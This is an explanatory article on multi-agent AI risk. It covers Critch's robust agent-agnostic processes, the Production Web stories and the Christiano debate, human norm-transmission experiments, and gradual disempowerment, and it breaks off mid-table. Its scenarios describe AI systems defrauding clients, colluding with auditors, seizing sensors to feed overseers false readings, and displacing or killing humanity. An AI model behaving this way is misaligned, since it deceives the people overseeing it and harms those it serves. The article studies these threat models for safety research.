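# Multi-agent AI systems and the safety of emergent collective processes

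## What makes a group process robust and indifferent to its members

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal. The word covers trading programs, firms and people, but today it usually means a language model with tools, which is a program that reads and writes text and can also run code, search the web or send messages to get a task done. Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Examples include ten programs that a company sets to work on one piece of software, and the pricing programs of ten rival shops that have never exchanged a message.

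Much AI safety research aims to align single systems, meaning to make each one try to do what its developers or users want. But a group of agents can settle into a pattern of behaviour that no member chose, and the pattern can outlast the members, so that correcting or switching off one agent changes very little.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch named such patterns in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021. A RAAP is a process among several agents that has "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". Critch wanted to describe how humanity could die out in a multipolar world, one with many powerful actors and no dominant one, without any single person or machine being the cause.

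Critch gives the harmless example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front, who choose the route the others follow, may change several times along the way and the group still arrives.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explains "agent-agnostic" through roles. Gilbert argues that, in some settings, roles such as producer and consumer in a market explain the decisions that set a group on its path better than the particular agents who hold those roles. To understand such a failure, one would ask whether the market had monopolies, what part regulation played and whether unions existed, and would not expect the conduct of particular firms to explain it fully. Gilbert's reading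 is more economic than Critch's restaurant example suggests. Gilbert sees certain kinds of market failure as the most likely route to disaster, and concludes that governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

### Two properties that can come apart

A process is robust if it returns to its course after a disturbance, such as the loss of some of its agents. It is agent-agnostic if its outcome changes little when different agents fill its roles. A process can have either property without the other.

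A touring band with one famous singer is robust, because it can recover from a cancelled date, a broken-down van or a drummer who quits. It is not agent-agnostic, because the audience would leave if a stranger sang instead. A school telephone chain is agent-agnostic but not robust. Each parent rings the next one on a list to pass on the news that snow has closed the school. Any parent can take any place on the list, but if one sleeps through the call, nobody further down gets the news.

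The school could make its phone chain robust by asking the last parent to call the first, who would start the chain again if that call didn't come. This adds a control loop, which is feedback that corrects deviations and keeps a process on course, as a thermostat does for room temperature. Critch suspects that every robust agent-agnostic process depends on such a loop. For the walkers, the loop is their habit of looking around for the others and catching up. In the Production Web, Critch's story of an economy that stops needing people, it is competition, because companies that automate less fall behind those that automate more. This loop lies in the relations between companies, not within any one of them. An observer who has spotted it can predict that automation will generally increase without knowing which company will take which step. Critch was unsure about the word "robust" and asked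 readers whether "resilient" might be better.

Robustness and indifference to members determine what kind of remedy can work. An agent-level intervention changes one or more agents, for instance by retraining them or shutting them down. A structural intervention changes the rules, channels or incentives under which agents interact. An agent-level intervention, replacing the singer, is enough to end the band. Almost any disturbance will break the telephone chain. A process with both properties is harder to stop, because its feedback loop corrects disturbances and a new agent does what its predecessor did.

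In Critch's restaurant example, to keep one person from going, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the plan than to dissuade that person alone. By analogy, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not avert a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the structure around it. The example illustrates this claim but does not prove it. Critch compares the focus on agents and the focus on processes to chemistry and biology, two ways of describing the same human body, and calls both types of intervention "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".

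A process is agent-agnostic only across some range of replacements. Replacing one hungry walker with another doesn't stop the walk, but replacing the whole group with people who have just eaten probably would. Much of the disagreement about Critch's idea is about how wide that range is. If every powerful AI system had a strong enough preference against pushing humans aside, the agent-focused remedy Critch describes, competition might no longer lead where Critch fears. But if competition eliminates the systems that hold back, the remedy fails unless something also reduces the competitive pressure. One reader of the post firmly took the first view, replying that the biggest problems do have to do with agency and that the post was a distraction from them.

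### From rules to processes

Critch argues that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs" (robust agent-agnostic processes). A mechanism is a set of rules for interaction. A field, in the sociological sense, is a social arena where the surrounding structure explains people's desires and actions better than free choice or chance does.

Suppose a city pays its bus drivers by the passenger. This pay rule is the mechanism. It makes drivers on the same route rivals for the people waiting at each stop, and this rivalry is the field. The drivers race one another from stop to stop, and the racing is the process. If the city dismisses its most reckless drivers, their replacements will face the same rivalry and will probably race too. If the city pays by the hour instead, drivers no longer have this reason to race.

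This is why Critch treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules under which self-interested participants would produce it. Critch proposes lowering competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and introducing more cooperative ways of interacting, but concedes that nobody has yet worked out what level is tolerable in any given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

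Critch advises against describing the process as an agent, for example by saying that the market "wants" automation, because this would cause more confusion than it is worth. For those who insist, the post offers an informal definition under which a RAAP could count as an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the "host" agents that carry it out, and if it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. The warning seems sound. The bus race has no plan, and nobody can negotiate with it or retrain it. Talking about what the race wants draws attention away from the payment rule, which the city can change.

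The same robustness can protect people. Critch says that not all RAAPs are bad, and endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, which Critch reads as an attempt to start a process that would guard society. Critch's other example is the high-reliability organisation, social scientists' term for bodies such as aircraft carriers that do dangerous work with few accidents. An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, so its safety routines have to keep working when experienced officers leave.

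### An arbitrary norm in a darkened room

In an experiment published in 1961, the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell built a small group process of this kind and replaced everyone in it. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light appears to move in a completely dark room. Because the movement is not real, people have little basis for estimating its distance, and they rely heavily on what others in the room say.

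*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) describes the design of Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, which had six conditions. Two were controls, in which one or three ordinary participants made estimates without interference. In the other four, groups of two to four people included one to three confederates, whom the experimenters had planted to give exaggerated answers. The condition with the most confederates had three of them and one ordinary participant. The confederates said the light moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas people left to themselves said about 4. After each round, a newcomer who knew nothing of the plan replaced a confederate, so that by the fourth round no confederates remained. The experimenters then kept replacing members one at a time, and counted each replacement as a generation.

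According to Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, significant traces of the norm remained for about four or five generations after the last of the confederates who introduced it had left. Estimates then tended to return to the level of the control groups. Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest conditions might produce a tradition that lasted without visible loss, but none did. The number of confederates made little clear difference.

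In their explanation, each newcomer gave estimates a little lower than those of the people already in the room, and so a little closer to what the newcomer would have said alone. The next newcomer learned from these lowered estimates and lowered them again. Copying preserved some of the norm, but each replacement moved the estimates closer to what people perceived on their own. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports that Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

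MacNeil and Sherif thought this too pessimistic. People's natural estimates ranged over about seven inches, but the confederates' answers had varied by only one, so the planted norm was oddly rigid as well as far too high. They repeated the experiment with teenage boys and two planted norms, each seven inches wide. One ran from 9 to 15 inches, and the more arbitrary one ran from 15 to 21. After the last confederate left, they followed the groups for eight more generations.

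| Generation after the last confederate left | 9–15 inch norm: estimates still in range | 9–15 inch norm: median estimate | 15–21 inch norm: estimates still in range | 15–21 inch norm: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 in | 63% | 16.5 in |
| 2 | 83% | 10.5 in | 28% | 12.5 in |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 in | 5% | 7.7 in |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 in | 1% | 6.5 in |
| 8 | 27% | 7.5 in | 2% | 6.0 in |

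Robustness comes in degrees. In the fourth generation, 72% of the estimates under the milder norm still fell within the range that the confederates had set. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in that generation had ever sat with a confederate. The more extreme norm had almost vanished by then. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the two norms is large.

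A norm can last much longer when there is no pressure to change it. MacNeil and Sherif describe a study by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in which groups of three had to name numbers that added up to a target without discussing it. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one. By the fourth generation, the groups with the complicated procedure had replaced it with an easier one. Those with the easy procedure kept it through all 11 generations, although other procedures would have worked equally well.

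Changing the setting also alters how long a tradition lasts, even when the participants are much the same. In 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with the light, but told some participants to think of the group as an organisation. Kashima (2014) explains in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* that, under this instruction, people may retire and others may take their places, but the office remains the same. That framing alone made newcomers take up the norm more faithfully. Zucker (1987) later named formal structures "not tied to particular actors or situations" as one defining element of an institution. Such structures are close to what Critch would call agent-agnostic.

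Caldwell and Eve found that people stayed closer to an existing design when they could not tell whether a new one would earn them more. Chains of five participants built towers from dry spaghetti and modelling clay, and earned more for taller ones. The first builder in each chain saw photographs of two towers that the experimenters had built to one design, and later builders saw the work of the two before them. In some chains, the experimenters also told participants that their tower would have to survive a series of structural tests before anyone measured it, although there were no tests. The third, fourth and fifth builders in these chains still copied recognisable features of the original design, which they had never seen, whereas in the other chains its influence had disappeared by that point.

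These experiments show that a pattern can survive a complete change of membership, and that how long it lasts depends on the setting. They don't fully support Critch's larger claim, because nobody in the darkened room was trying to stop the norm or lost anything by abandoning it. MacNeil and Sherif note that their task hardly engaged the participants, and that attitudes in politics or religion can persist for generations even when they have become harmful. Critch's competing companies also differ from the participants, because a company that departs from the pattern ends up worse off. That kind of feedback loop should keep a process on course more firmly than imitation does, but the experiments did not include one.

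### Forerunners and three questions

Critch acknowledges that parts of the idea are older. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. Critch adds that tight coupling can itself grow through a RAAP, because engineers often need more of it to patch the problems it causes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), asked who perpetuates a system that everyone in it hates. He answered "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, which stands in for a culprit when no particular agent is to blame. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote of structural risk, which arises from the relationship between actors, as when two armed states distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. Critch's contribution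 is to ask which control loop keeps the process running and to stress that the agents who carry out its steps are interchangeable.

Both points can be investigated by asking three questions about any case in which a group of agents seems to have gone wrong together. The first is what feedback sustains the process. Without feedback, the case may be a series of separate mistakes, or a single mistake with many victims. The second is what changes when other agents take over the roles. The direct way to find out is a replacement test, which swaps or removes agents while keeping the setting the same, as Jacobs and Campbell did. The third is what stopped or redirected the process. If retraining or removing a few agents was enough, the process was less robust or less agent-agnostic than it seemed. If it ended only when someone changed the rules, channels or incentives, Critch's description fits better.

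## The Production Web: a story of an economy that stops needing people

The Production Web, Critch's main example of a harmful robust agent-agnostic process, is a piece of fiction. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story four times, with different participants and at different speeds, and each time humanity dies out. Critch blames competition for this ending. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the ending depends on the machines working against their owners, which they do in every version. Aligning each AI system with the people it works for would prevent this disaster if Christiano is right, but would not be enough if Critch is right.

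### From management software to ruined farmland

The first version, 1a, begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle disputes between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it begin to fall behind.

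The most automated firms negotiate faster and close more deals, and they start to trade heavily with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. Together these firms can run without input from outside companies. One of them develops software that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most firms in the web have no human workers. The workers have retired with generous packages, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.

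Oversight fails for mundane reasons. Human-run banks are too slow for the new firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors can no longer trace their payments. Courts look for harm to consumers and find only low prices. Even the boards of the automated companies can't tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply most basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The firms no longer have to keep people content. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, dwindle until nobody can survive.

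### The same ending with different participants

In Version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. The new software writes code from plain-language instructions, and firms that still write their own code fall behind. Some companies use it to create automated negotiators. Later, one company automates management too, by building a program that decides what the firm should make next and passes instructions to the coding software.

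In version 1c, banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of payments. Governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how society will benefit. But a few countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

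In Version 1d, most of this happens in little more than a year. A company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. There are dozens of DAOs by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO buys up property companies and builds free homes, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. DAOs give cars, yachts and extra houses to homeowners who might otherwise object to falling house prices. They also choose the news that most people read. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. The three DAOs divide the planet between them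 to avoid a war.

Critch compares 1a with 1b and concludes that it does not matter which jobs software takes over first, so long as it eventually takes over both. He compares 1a with 1c and concludes that it does not matter whether new firms replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. The web has to grow too fast for the institutions that track and regulate it to keep up, but it does not matter which companies or programs drive that growth.

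The four stories do not count as four pieces of evidence, because one author chose all their endings. Jacobs and Campbell, by contrast, could not know in advance how long their planted norm would survive. Critch argues more modestly that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces in them are familiar.

### A small model of the competition

A simple calculation shows how such a force could work. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no real industry. Suppose that every firm is either automated or run by people, and that the number of automated firms grows faster by a constant margin, *s*. The odds of a firm being automated are the number of automated firms divided by the number of human-run ones. They grow as

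odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(*st*)

If 1% of firms are automated at the start, the odds are 1 to 99. With *s* = 0.5 a year, they rise by about 65% every year. Half of all firms are automated when the odds reach 1, which takes ln(99) ÷ 0.5, or about 9.2 years.

| Change made at the start | Years until half of firms are automated |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| Remove half of the automated firms | 10.6 |
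| Remove nine in ten of the automated firms | 13.8 |
| Halve the advantage, to *s* = 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Abolish the advantage, so that *s* = 0 | Never |

Removing any half of the automated firms halves the odds, but growth restores them in about 1.4 years. A government could hold automation at 1% by closing half of the automated firms every 1.4 years, but it would have to keep doing this forever. If it instead cancelled their advantage, perhaps with a tax, the share would stay at 1% without further closures. This illustrates Critch's contrast between agent-level interventions, such as the closures, and structural ones, such as the tax.

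The model's result matches Critch's because both assume a steady advantage that comes from the market and not from any particular firm. One reviewer, who considered the post among the most important on its subject, doubted this assumption. The reviewer pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against firms that get rid of their staff. Either would make *s* smaller, and a strong enough backlash could make it negative.

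Another effect works in the opposite direction. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, retells the story and adds that fast firms prefer to deal with other fast firms. An automated company gains little from instant negotiation if its supplier takes a week to reply. The advantage of automating would then grow as more firms did it, so the same tax would achieve more in the second year than in the eighth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) also lists selection pressures among seven factors that can underlie failures in groups of AI agents.

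### Christiano's objection

The model includes the number of automated firms, but not what they do with their output. Christiano accepted that competition would lead firms to automate, produce a great deal and reinvest most of the proceeds. But a firm aligned with its shareholders would do the same, and would be just as efficient as its rivals and trade in the same network. Christiano therefore asked at what point the firms in the story use their resources against their shareholders' interests.

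Suppose a pension fund owns an automated steel company. The company sells steel to robot factories and pays the proceeds to pensioners, who spend them on things like food and heating. It may never employ another person, but it still benefits the pensioners. Competition rewards firms for producing, not for treating production as an end in itself, and a firm that produces for the sake of its pensioners can produce just as much.

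In the model, this means splitting the automated firms into aligned and misaligned ones. If both kinds grow at the same rate, selection favours neither, and the ratio between them never changes. An economy that starts with nine aligned firms for every misaligned one will still have that ratio when selection has eliminated the last human-run firm.

Critch's four versions differ in the order of automation, the fate of the banks, the strictness of regulation and the speed of events, but not in the machines' goals. In all of them, a firm's true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters trained for productive business. Christiano read this as a plain statement that the firms are misaligned. He argued that an aligned chief executive program would explain to the worried board what was happening, and that if food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure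 them as the machines in the story work to secure electricity.

Looking after people might cost something, so firms that didn't do it would grow faster. Christiano thought the cost was far too small to matter. He estimated that if one investor saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, the investor's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of an economy that large.

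Others in the thread agreed. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought the failures in the stories came from ordinary misalignment between each system and its user. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economy, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He argued that if these governments had honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time, and that there would be few enough governments to reach an agreement. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

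### Critch's replies

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Treating an almost aligned system as perfectly aligned could be as misleading as treating 0.9999 as 1 in that calculation, because small departures may add up over very many decisions. The comparison is fair only if the departures accumulate and nobody corrects them, and Critch went on to explain why that might happen.

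At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly so the directors can tell it when its decisions stray from what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to carry on without them, and insists even when the program warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one keeping them. The boards also fail to reach a deal to keep them, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Critch called this a bargaining failure and admitted that the original post should have used that term.

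Christiano replied that this program was a textbook case of misalignment. Alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep their owners content from day to day while drifting away from what the owners really want, as well as systems that behave well only when someone is checking.

Another commenter suggested that the two were picturing different meetings. If a small team could correct the program in a couple of days, the program was already nearly aligned, and competition did the damage by leaving no time for the correction. If correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it, the program was badly misaligned all along. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected such checks to become much harder as systems grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay easy but thought competition would leave no time for them.

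Critch also told a story about two rival cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group forms that cares only about efficient business, and it makes A richer and more powerful. By the time A's leaders see the danger, they are too weak to stop the group, and B copies it to keep up. The AI systems in this story do exactly what the business-minded group wants. Christiano asked why that group would grow faster, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch answered that simple goals are easier to agree on. For example, a deal between two companies to produce more is easier to write down than a deal to safeguard human values.

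Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business to American firms that charged for theirs, so the market would select against the cooperation that Critch's argument depended on. He asked for a concrete example of such cooperation that would survive competition, but they left the question open. This is the weakest point in Critch's defence. A group must grow faster than the rest of an economy to take it over, and being easy to negotiate with could plausibly help it do so, but Critch never showed how this would work in practice.

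Another commenter gave a simpler illustration of the general claim that aligning each agent is not enough. In it, two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Training has taught them to reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If the only equilibrium is an all-out struggle for resources, they may make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are mostly aligned. Critch and Russell describe the general problem as "multi/multi delegation", in which many people rely on many AI systems, and the systems may undo one another's work as in a prisoner's dilemma.

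The example proves that mostly aligned systems could cause a disaster together, but not that they would. The same commenter pointed out that a system that planned by predicting what people would approve of would reject this equilibrium, which people would hardly approve of. Also, machines not capable enough to negotiate their way out of mutual ruin might not be capable enough to take over an economy.

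### The same disaster with misaligned machines

A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a scenario that ends in much the same way. AI systems run factories, invest money and design drones. Soon people can no longer follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results. Investors watch their account balances, for instance, and generals check whether their cities survive in simulated wars.

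Early on, the machines cheat. A financial adviser program puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the city's communications and everything still looks fine from outside. People respond sensibly by penalising the systems whenever a fraud comes to light, auditing the auditors, and installing more cameras and sensors. The systems learn to avoid anything people might later discover.

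For a long time this works, and people are healthier and happier than before. But machines now build the sensors, guard them and interpret what they record. In the end, machines seize or disable the sensors and replace the data with false readings that always look perfect, while people are dead or powerless. Each machine has achieved its aim, which was to produce results that people would judge to be good.

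Competition also discourages people from shutting the system down at an intermediate stage, when they still could, because a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. In reply to a question from Critch, Christiano said that the disaster happened because every machine was misaligned, not because well-meaning machines interacted badly. He said that changing what individual machines were trying to do would have prevented it. The story is not Christiano's central forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he placed it around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

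The two stories would look nearly identical to someone living through them, with a long boom, growing confusion and a point after which nobody can switch the machines off. But the remedies differ. Better sensors only delay the end in Christiano's story, because the machines eventually control the sensors, while in Critch's a treaty between the boards to keep meeting their chief executives might be enough.

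### Later versions and a change of argument

Critch and Russell revised the story in 2023. In their version, the automated firms learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Some companies keep human workers out of idealism and fail because their products cost more. In their ending, people may manage to organise a shutdown, but it would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. Otherwise they may have to fight the automated companies, or may die before they can agree on what to do.

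Critch and Russell explain how an industry could become hard to stop using the example of ant species that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees. People who relied on automated firms for all their food would be in a similar position. Critch and Russell also point to oil and tobacco companies, which people built and then found very difficult to regulate. These comparisons support the claim that dependence makes control harder. They are a weaker answer to Christiano, because oil companies pay dividends to their shareholders.

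The next version, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), answers Christiano's question in a new way. Critch gave humanity only about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put the chance of extinction through loss of control over one of the first systems with general, human-like abilities at about 35%. He assigned the other 50% to extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive that stage and then gradually hand the economy over to machines. In the 2021 thread, he had put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures, ending in extinction this century, at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. The categories don't match exactly and all the figures are personal judgements, but Critch had clearly become much more pessimistic.

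The 2024 post divides industry into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy supplies what machines need, and includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves only people, and includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Critch expects the machine economy to grow and the human economy to decline, because between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate it. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some would hold it out of selfishness or short-sightedness, others because they dislike humanity or think of AI systems as its children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

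In this version the AI may be perfectly obedient, and more obedience would not help, because the people giving the orders don't mind the outcome. That removes Christiano's puzzle about why loyal machines would betray their owners, but it does not explain why the owners who don't mind should prevail. If they held 5% of the economy and their firms grew no faster than anyone else's, they would still hold 5% in a hundred years. They need either a growth advantage or a way to harm everyone from a minority position, such as pollution or armed conflict, both of which Critch mentions.

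Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He had co-founded a healthcare company for this purpose, so he had a stake in the proposal. One reader asked how anyone could maintain such protection in practice, and doubted that people would die from a slow industrial decline, since technology capable of running the whole economy could probably kill them much faster.

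*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) changes who owns the machines in the story. Robots become popular companions, and people campaign for their rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. They promise their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for their creators and supporters. They become the main producers and consumers, then outnumber humans as voters. Landowners cover their fields with solar panels because the panels earn more than crops. Most of the remaining humans starve, and machines kill those who resort to violence.

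In the 2025 version, the robots own themselves, so shareholders largely disappear and Christiano's steel company no longer has a pension fund as an owner. This happens because of a law as well as competition, and legislators could refuse to pass that law. The 2025 version is therefore easier to reconcile with obedient AI than the original, and easier to prevent at one identifiable step.

### Where the two sides part

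The disagreement is about whether alignment would be enough to avoid the Production Web, which is a narrower question than whether aligning each agent is enough for existential safety. Christiano thought it would be enough to avoid the Production Web, but he also wrote that AI creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment. Critch never argued that cooperation alone would be enough. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that they needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either would make them implausible. Critch agreed. That was a large concession, since it implies that good enough alignment would prevent the disaster, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 argument about obedient machines.

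They differ first over whether aligned agents would coordinate. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives would not each notice the danger, warn their boards and start brokering an agreement with the other companies. Kosoy added that if each system served its user well, people could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. A later commenter pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an American and a Chinese AI design a joint successor whose first duty is to enforce a treaty between them. Critch thought that alignment would not automatically bring skill at bargaining, and Christiano conceded this. The remaining dispute is whether the skill would come in time, since an agreement reached after the factories are well defended would do little for the people outside them.

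They also differ over whom firms serve. Christiano's argument relies on companies passing their gains on to shareholders, who use the money to live well. One commenter doubted that companies aim at this even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, trapping its customers, some of whom own its shares, or ruining a rival in which its own investors hold a stake. A machine that maximised the share price would do the same more effectively. This seems a better reply to Christiano than any of Critch's, because it doesn't depend on the machine's goals drifting. But it describes a familiar fault in companies, and regulators already try to limit the damage.

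Both disputes depend on how much safety slows a firm's growth. If aligned firms grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly than misaligned ones, the ratio of aligned to misaligned firms halves in about 69 years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. If the margin is 10 points, the ratio halves in about seven years. Christiano expected a tiny margin unless alignment proved difficult. Critch expected the need for coordination to slow firms too, and thought that small advantages, each too minor to alarm a regulator, would add up. A participant in a later debate suggested that the margin might be large because proving a system aligned beyond reasonable doubt could be slow and expensive, even when the system is aligned. A company willing to release a system that merely seems aligned would then get to market first.

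Finally, they disagree about which problem is more neglected. Critch argued in 2021 that technology companies already have strong reasons to make their products do what customers want, so an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how companies and countries could bargain. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field takes years to build, and that customers might be happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job. By 2024, Critch thought the effective altruism (EA) community no longer neglected loss of control, and that the neglected subject was what would happen to human industries after it.

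Similar disagreements followed when Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that people could gradually lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such outcomes about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and why society could not deal with the problems as they appear. One answer to the last question, found in Critch's original story, is that life improves for years before it gets worse, which gives the least reason to act to the people who are in the best position to do so.

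### The missing case study

All these arguments concern imaginary companies. One reader who liked Critch's post asked instead for a study of a single RAAP that would explain its causes, the evidence that it exists, and how it bears on various threats. The reader also wondered whether competition was one process or several, since pressure to pursue what is easy to measure, such as profit, might be a separate process.

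Such a study could start with an ordinary industry like parcel delivery. Researchers would compare how fast heavily automated companies and their rivals grew to get a real value for *s*. They would then look for a year in which a large automated company went bankrupt or had to close, and check whether and how soon others replaced it. Last, they would check where the gains went. If automated delivery firms paid their owners and served their customers as well as the older firms did, Critch would be right about the spread of automation and Christiano would be right that it need not turn against people.

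## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that drift from human control

In the Production Web, governments, banks and public opinion matter mainly because they fail to stop the companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as parts of one process. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and that AI could remove this need step by step. This could happen without any machine seizing power or even disobeying an instruction. Companies, officials and ordinary users would each do what suited them at the time, and people would end up unable to command resources or influence what happened to them.

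"Gradual Disempowerment" extends the word "aligned" from AI systems to institutions, and calls an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also do it implicitly because institutions depend on them, though this influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it. A government that relies on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

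### What each institution needs from people

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Largely the same people earn and spend this money, so businesses make money by producing things that people want. If AI does most of the work, most households will lose their main source of income unless someone redistributes the proceeds, and businesses will shift to serving whoever has the money.

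Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave fewer jobs to move to. The shift can start before AI is able to do the work. A student who expects software to replace translators has less reason to become one, and a translation agency has less reason to train her, so human competition is weaker by the time the software arrives.

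Culture depends on people to spread it. Some ideas and customs spread because they help those who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a movement that ruins its followers usually dies out, because their community cannot compete with others. This limits how much harm an ideology can do. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without healthy human followers, and this limit would disappear.

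An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The pattern has therefore survived a change of model, in a small and mostly harmless replacement test. It is not very robust, though, because AI companies now usually modify their public models to suppress it.

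States need people's obedience as well as their taxes. Even dictators have to staff their security forces with people. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families of its police officers risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Automated police and tax offices would free governments from many of these constraints.

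In each case, *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### From automated income to weaker voters

Institutions are supposed to correct one another. If the economy stops paying people, for example, the state can tax companies and distribute the money. This might not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. A country collects 100 units of revenue a year, mostly from people's wages and purchases. Then AI automates most work, the economy grows, and revenue doubles.

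| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's wages and purchases | 80 | 20 |
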